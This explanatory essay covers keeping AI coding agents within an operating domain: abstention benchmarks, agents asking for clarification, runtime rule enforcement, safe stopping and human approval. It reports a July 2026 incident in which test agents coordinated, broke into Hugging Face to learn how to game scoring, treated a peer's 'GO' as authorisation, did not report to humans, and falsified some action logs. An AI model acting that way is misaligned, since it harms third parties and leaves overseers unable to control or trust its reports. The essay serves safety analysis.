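A practical approach is to define a domain for one deployment of the agent and leave its underlying model general. In aviation, Werner and colleagues derive the learned part's ODD from the whole system's OD, a breakdown of the system's functions and a description of how it will operate. The company could likewise start from a single job, such as updating the third-party libraries in its billing program. The limits below are invented.

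| Condition | Signal | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of task | The form that starts the run | Library updates only |
| Access | The rights of the agent's account | One branch and the test system |
| Size of the change | Comparison of the files before and after | 200 lines |
| Tests | Share of the affected code that the tests execute | At least 80% |
| Version | Identifiers of the model, instructions, tools and memory | The same as in testing |

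If the agent breaks a limit, the company discards the branch and an engineer does the update. This arrangement comes much closer to meeting all six conditions. The boundary is written down, every limit has a signal, nothing reaches customers before a merge, and the engineers know their own program. It doesn't guarantee that an update inside the limits is correct, since tests can execute a line of code without checking its result.

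The company also has to enforce the narrow domain through the agent's access and tools. The network that Paul and colleagues tested for keeping an aircraft on the runway can output only two numbers, whatever its input. A general model can still write emails or delete databases if its tools allow it, even when its manual mentions only library updates. Tesla's manual similarly limited Autopilot's domain, but the car did not enforce the limit. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* includes restricted tools in its definition of a domain-specific agent and proposes rule-based guardrails for such agents.

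Narrowing the operating domain makes it feasible to gather the evidence, but it still takes time. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes about 300 independent updates without a failure. At 20 updates a week that is 15 weeks, so if the supplier replaces the model every three months, no trial finishes before the model changes. Replaying old updates is much faster, but it is only good evidence if they resemble the new ones.

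The larger loss is the work the agent no longer does. Suppose the company has 1,000 software tasks a month, and an agent saves one hour on each of 350 routine updates and two hours on each of the other 650.

| Arrangement | Hours saved each month, before the cost of errors |
|---|---|
| Agent does all tasks without review | 1,650 |
| Agent does only the routine updates | 350 |
| Agent does the updates and drafts the rest, with an hour's review of each draft | 1,000 |

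Confining the agent to library updates gives up 79% of the possible saving. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the agent makes errors on other tasks and how serious they are. If each error takes 20 hours to fix, a 10% error rate on the other 650 tasks wastes 1,300 hours, which is all the time the agent saved on them. At 1% the loss is only 130 hours, and the restriction seems excessive unless one of those errors could delete the production database. As agents become more capable, a narrow domain therefore gives up more saved time, which will make companies less willing to accept one.

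Drafting with review recovers half of the lost saving only if an engineer can find the mistakes in an hour. The company can also widen the domain one kind of task at a time, as evidence accumulates. It might add repairs to two-decimal currencies next, because it has 280 replayed cases to support them. An engineer with an unusual request would still have to do the work or review it closely, and unusual requests are a large part of why companies want a general-purpose agent.

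## Detecting exits and stopping safely in AI agents

A company that confines its coding agent to library updates still has to find out when a particular update is too hard for it. Unlike a landing aid, a language-model agent can write that a request is missing information, goes beyond its instructions or cannot be fulfilled. If agents did this consistently, they could help identify work they can't do reliably, which is harder to check from outside than whether an action is permitted or within the limits of the task.

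### Declining questions that have no answer

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested how often language models decline to answer when they should. Its 20 data sets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one example, a dog's owner asks how much prednisone to give after a vet prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good response asks for the weight or explains that the dose depends on it. Other questions rest on a false premise, concern events after the model's training, or have no known answer. The mathematics and science questions are ordinary problems with the information needed to solve them removed.

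The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A second language model judged the responses and was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled, so small differences between models mean little. Recall varied widely between data sets, from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a medical set. Increasing model size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters within one family had almost no effect.

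Training models to write out intermediate reasoning steps before they answer made them less likely to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two such reasoning models with the models they were built from and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. When they let one of the reasoning models reason for longer, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but its abstention stayed flat or fell. The models often expressed doubt in the intermediate steps but still gave a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models can internally distinguish solvable from unsolvable problems but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones. Part of the problem is therefore that models fail to report exits they have already registered internally.

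Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the reward used in training. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn 0. Guessing then pays whenever there is any chance of being right. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points instead, and the answer is right with probability $p$, abstaining is the better choice when

$$p - c\,(1-p) < 0 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p < \frac{c}{1+c}$$

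With a penalty of 4 points, the model should answer only if it is at least 80% likely to be right. A developer could set the penalty according to how much harm a wrong answer does, but the model would still need a good estimate of how likely it is to be right.

Instructions that describe when to abstain are an easier, partial remedy. They raised recall without causing many more unnecessary refusals, although the researchers doubt that they fix the underlying weakness.

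The models in this study date from 2024 and early 2025, so the percentages don't describe the agents of late 2026. But the tendency to press on has persisted. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes much newer agents that rarely gave up on evaluation tasks, even when the tasks appeared impossible.

### How often a coding agent stops to ask

A benchmark question is either answerable or not, and the model sees all of it at once, but an agent may discover halfway through a task that something is missing. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic, examines how often agents then ask a question in real use. It compares requests for clarification by Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, with interruptions by users across about 500,000 sessions.

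As tasks got more complex, Claude Code asked questions more often and users interrupted it more often, but its questions increased faster. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more than twice as often as users interrupted it, according to Anthropic's summary of the study, reposted by CFA UK, a professional body for investment professionals.

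The reasons for stopping are more informative than the totals. These are the most common ones.

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
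| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Agents ask for access or approval to find out what they may do, and they ask about vague requests to find out what the user wants. None of the common reasons for stopping is that the agent often gets this kind of repair wrong. The invoice agent that rounded Kuwaiti dinars to two decimal places would have had no vague request to clarify and no missing access to ask for, so stopping for these reasons would not have prevented its error.

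Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. The study doesn't give a miss rate because it counts only the stops the agent made, just as a car's log records only the exits it detected. The largest group of interruptions, in which users stepped in to supply missing context, may include some of the misses, since the agent should sometimes have asked for that context. Claude itself sorted the stops into categories, and the data cover one company's product, used mostly for software.

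### Rules that run outside the model

An external program can check an agent's actions whether or not the agent has any doubts. *AgentSpec* does this with short rules. Suppose the invoice agent is about to change customer records:

1. **Proposed action.** The model chooses its next action, a write to a database. The enforcement program intercepts it before anything happens.
2. **Trigger.** The program looks for rules about this kind of event and finds one for database writes.
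3. **Condition.** It evaluates the rule's checks: the target is the production database, and there is no backup from the past hour.
4. **Response.** If both checks are true, the program does what the rule specifies. It can stop the run, ask the user, carry out a preset action such as making a backup, or have the model reconsider. If no rule applies, the write goes ahead.

With $u$ for the user's request and $\tau_i$ for the run up to step $i$, a rule with checks $p_1$ to $p_k$ takes effect when

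$$p_1(u,\tau_i) \wedge p_2(u,\tau_i) \wedge \dots \wedge p_k(u,\tau_i)$$

is true. Because $\tau_i$ contains the earlier steps, a rule can depend on history, for example by asking for approval of the third refund to the same customer. The formula also contains a trap. If a check returns "false" because it couldn't reach the backup server, the rule doesn't apply and the write goes through. This is the same mistake as treating a missing visibility reading as "no violation".

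*AgentSpec* tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. A coding agent was given 750 risky instructions and tried to run code for 422 of them. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper reports a rate of over 90%. Leaving out two categories in which the agent's code turned out not to contain the flaw in question gives about that rate (333 of 364, or 91%). The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 through as harmless, so about one alarm in six was unnecessary.

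For a household robot, the rules prevented every hazardous task in ten categories, such as pouring water over a laptop, but they also lowered the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. With the rules, a car complied in all eight driving scenarios in which it had previously broken a traffic rule or failed to finish its journey.

These are good results for risks that somebody has already described. The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the risks in the test data, so the experiment gives little indication of how well the rules would work against a risk that nobody had listed.

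Checking a rule's conditions is fast enough to do at runtime. It took 2.8 milliseconds on average for the coding agent, whose runs lasted about 25 seconds, so even 200 checks would add only about 0.6 seconds. Asking a person or a second model takes much longer, so the total delay depends on how often a rule requires either.

Writing the conditions is harder. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules, 96% of the robot actions they blocked were hazardous, but they caught only 71% of the hazards. One rule against spills banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Another didn't block putting a kettle full of wine on a burner. The rules for code sometimes protected only the sensitive files named in the examples.

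A person can correct each of these rules after noticing the gap. But some limits can't be written as rules, such as those that depend on whether a refund is fair or, in the invoice task, on what the engineer meant. A rule can pass such questions to a second language model, which then needs its own test evidence.

### Making it safe to stop

After an alarm, the simplest fallback is to stop. This is nearly always safe for a chatbot, since an unfinished answer changes nothing outside the conversation. But an agent that stops partway through a task may leave its surroundings in a worse state than if it had finished or never started.

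| Task | Result of stopping halfway | How to prepare for a stop |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code on a separate branch | Unfinished code that nobody uses | Discard the branch |
| Converting stored invoices to a new format | A database with two formats | Convert a copy and switch to it once it is complete |
| Paying a supplier | The bank has the order but the company's books don't show it | Give each payment a number that the bank accepts only once |
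| Emailing 5,000 customers | Some customers have the message and others don't | Get approval before the first email |

A checkpoint is a saved state that the system can return to. Say the agent converts a million invoices to a new format in batches of 10,000 and saves a checkpoint after each batch. If an alarm stops it after 437,200 invoices, the system can undo the last 7,200 and return to a known state at 430,000. This limits the damage but doesn't remove it. The other 570,000 invoices are still in the old format, so the billing program has to be able to read both formats until someone finishes the job. Working on a copy avoids this problem, but it requires more storage, and the copy has to be kept up to date as customers make new purchases.

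Payments need a different precaution. If the agent stops after sending an order but before recording it, the next run may treat the bill as unpaid and pay it again. Using the same payment number for both orders lets the bank reject the duplicate, but it doesn't reverse a payment to the wrong supplier. The company can ask for a refund, but the supplier has to agree.

Some operations therefore have a point of no return. Before take-off, for example, pilots calculate a speed above which they will continue even if an engine fails, because too little runway would be left to stop. An agent's designers can identify such points, move them as late in the task as possible and put the strictest checks just before them. After that point, the safest response to an alarm may be to finish the operation and then stop.

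#### Who approves, and how carefully

Human approval is most valuable for actions that nobody can undo, and there seem to be few of them. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million actions by agents of many customers, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. In a long task they still add up. If they were spread evenly, a 200-step task would contain 1.6 on average, and the chance of at least one would be

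$$1 - 0.992^{200} \approx 80\%$$

Asking about every step would mean 200 requests, while asking only about irreversible steps would mean one or two (though these steps probably cluster in certain tasks). A busy engineer is more likely to read two requests properly than 200.

By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action, and AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* lists running commands and editing files among the actions that need permission. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and that this rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

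Anthropic interprets this as a shift in supervision from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and this kind of supervision works well for code on a branch, but an interruption comes too late to stop a payment that takes a second. The share of actions with some form of human involvement also fell from 87% on the simplest tasks to 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic considers both figures upper bounds.

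None of these figures measures whether people read a request before they approve it, so a user who clicks "yes" 200 times without looking still counts as a human in the loop. The two fatal Florida crashes with Tesla's Autopilot are a reason to doubt that reviewers are attentive, since both drivers were formally supervising and neither was paying attention. A company could test its own reviewers by mixing in harmless dummy requests that they ought to refuse. Even if they refused all of 30 such requests, their true miss rate could still be 10%.

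Anthropic argues against rules that would require approval of every action, because they would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. This argument is sound for reversible actions but much weaker for the 0.8% of actions that are irreversible, because only approval in advance lets human supervision prevent the harm.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well agents can find and use weaknesses in the software it provides. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access, on its own target. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have.

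METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what happened. Two staff members from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had set up a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 of these agents later took part in the attack. According to the report, most of the activity came from an internal model and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

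Much of it began with tasks the agents couldn't solve. OpenAI reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. Many agents looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They expected a check on how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI had not switched one on, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

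#### Who noticed, and when

| Date | Who | What they noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | Saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff | Opened an investigation after agent activity had caused an outage, and closed some weaknesses |
| 7 July | OpenAI | Approved a restart of the evaluations |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | Cut off the agents' access, two days after they had broken into its servers |
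| 16 July | Hugging Face | Disclosed the intrusion publicly |
| 19 July | OpenAI's security monitoring | Raised an alert about unusual activity, after which OpenAI began stopping the runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI's investigators | Connected the activity with the attack on Hugging Face |

The victim reacted six days before the agents' own operator. OpenAI had an earlier warning, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know what the agents' communication meant. In the terms of the safety argument for automated lorries, someone had observed the relevant condition, but nobody had concluded from it that the agents were outside their limits.

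OpenAI's monitors, which read its models' written reasoning, were not running on these evaluations. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is for the August version of the system on an incident OpenAI already understood, so it doesn't establish how well the system would detect a new one. METR had agreed not to assess the safeguards, so it neither confirms nor disputes the claim.

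The fallback worked only in part. Cutting off access was effective because it didn't depend on the agents' cooperation. But most of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, before Hugging Face cut off access, and METR could not find out why. Had they kept going, the attack might have been much larger by the time anyone intervened.

#### The agents recognised the boundary

Unlike a car that misses a change in the weather because it lacks information, many of these agents had the information and wrote it down. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (HF is Hugging Face). METR found no case in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of its task.

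Agents that recognised the boundary rarely stopped. Some refused to take part. One vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner and ask for access, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). But of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. OpenAI describes one agent that paused because it lacked authorisation, then treated another agent's "GO" on the message board as permission.

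METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six in which an agent considered reporting what was going on to a human. None did so. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, and some raised their concerns with the other agents instead. An operator can fix the lack of a way to report by giving every agent a simple way to reach a person. Agents might not use it, though, since METR saw none that looked for one.

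OpenAI is now training its models with graders that reward them for identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. The abstention results show why this change in incentives is needed, but OpenAI's account includes no results from the training yet. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI also expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Staff rightly need evidence to let the activity continue, but 30 minutes is still long for agents that can act within seconds. OpenAI says it aims to shut down severe cases automatically.

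It's unclear how far the incident applies to an ordinary coding agent. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack infrastructure during this test fell more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software of its public product. The invoice agent would also usually have a solvable task, and it wouldn't have many other agents urging it on. But The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents of agent misbehaviour across the major AI companies, so the behaviour isn't limited to one model.

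### What an agent's own report is worth

Fog can take a car outside its operating domain regardless of what its software does, but an AI agent's exit can be a step in its own plan, taken because it helps complete the task. If the agent reports its own exits, the process that chose the forbidden action also writes the report about it. Engineers already avoid monitors that share a camera with the system they watch. Self-reporting has the same weakness to a greater degree, because the monitor and the agent are the same system.

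The July incident shows that this problem can extend to the records. In at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, agents falsified part of their action logs. The cases METR found were small trials in which the agents tried to deceive the automatic scorer, with very little sign that they intended to deceive people. An investigator reading those logs would still have been misled about what the agents had done. Like a flight recorder, an agent's log needs to be protected from changes by the system it records.

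The agents' written reasoning was better evidence than their logs, and it is the main source for what is known about their motives. METR noticed that the agents seemed uninterested in disguising it. This may not always hold. Kirichenko and colleagues caution that the logic in such reasoning may be misleading, and a monitor that reads it depends on the model continuing to write down what it is about to do.

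There is still a strong case for keeping self-report. Most of a coding agent's exits probably happen because it misunderstands a request, lacks a fact or attempts a repair that is too hard, and it has nothing to gain by hiding these problems. External rules handle such exits worst. Claude Code catches some of them every day by asking about vague requests.

Some invented numbers show how far this goes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 runs leave their limits, 90 through honest incompetence and 10 because the agent pursues something forbidden. The agent reports 70% of the honest exits, none of the others, and raises no false alarms. That leaves 937 runs without a report, of which 27 contain an honest exit and 10 a pursued one:

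$$\frac{27+10}{937} \approx 3.9\% \qquad\qquad \frac{10}{937} \approx 1.1\%$$

The agent's silence lowers the overall chance of an exit from 10% to 3.9%. But the chance of a pursued exit, the kind that could do the most damage, rises slightly from 1% to 1.1%, so silence gives no reassurance about that kind. A company that tested self-report only on honest mistakes would measure a 70% detection rate and might wrongly apply it to pursued exits too.

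The system should therefore pause when an agent reports that it lacks information or permission, since the worst outcome is usually an unnecessary question. It must enforce the limits on access and irreversible actions just as firmly when the agent reports nothing or reports that all is well.
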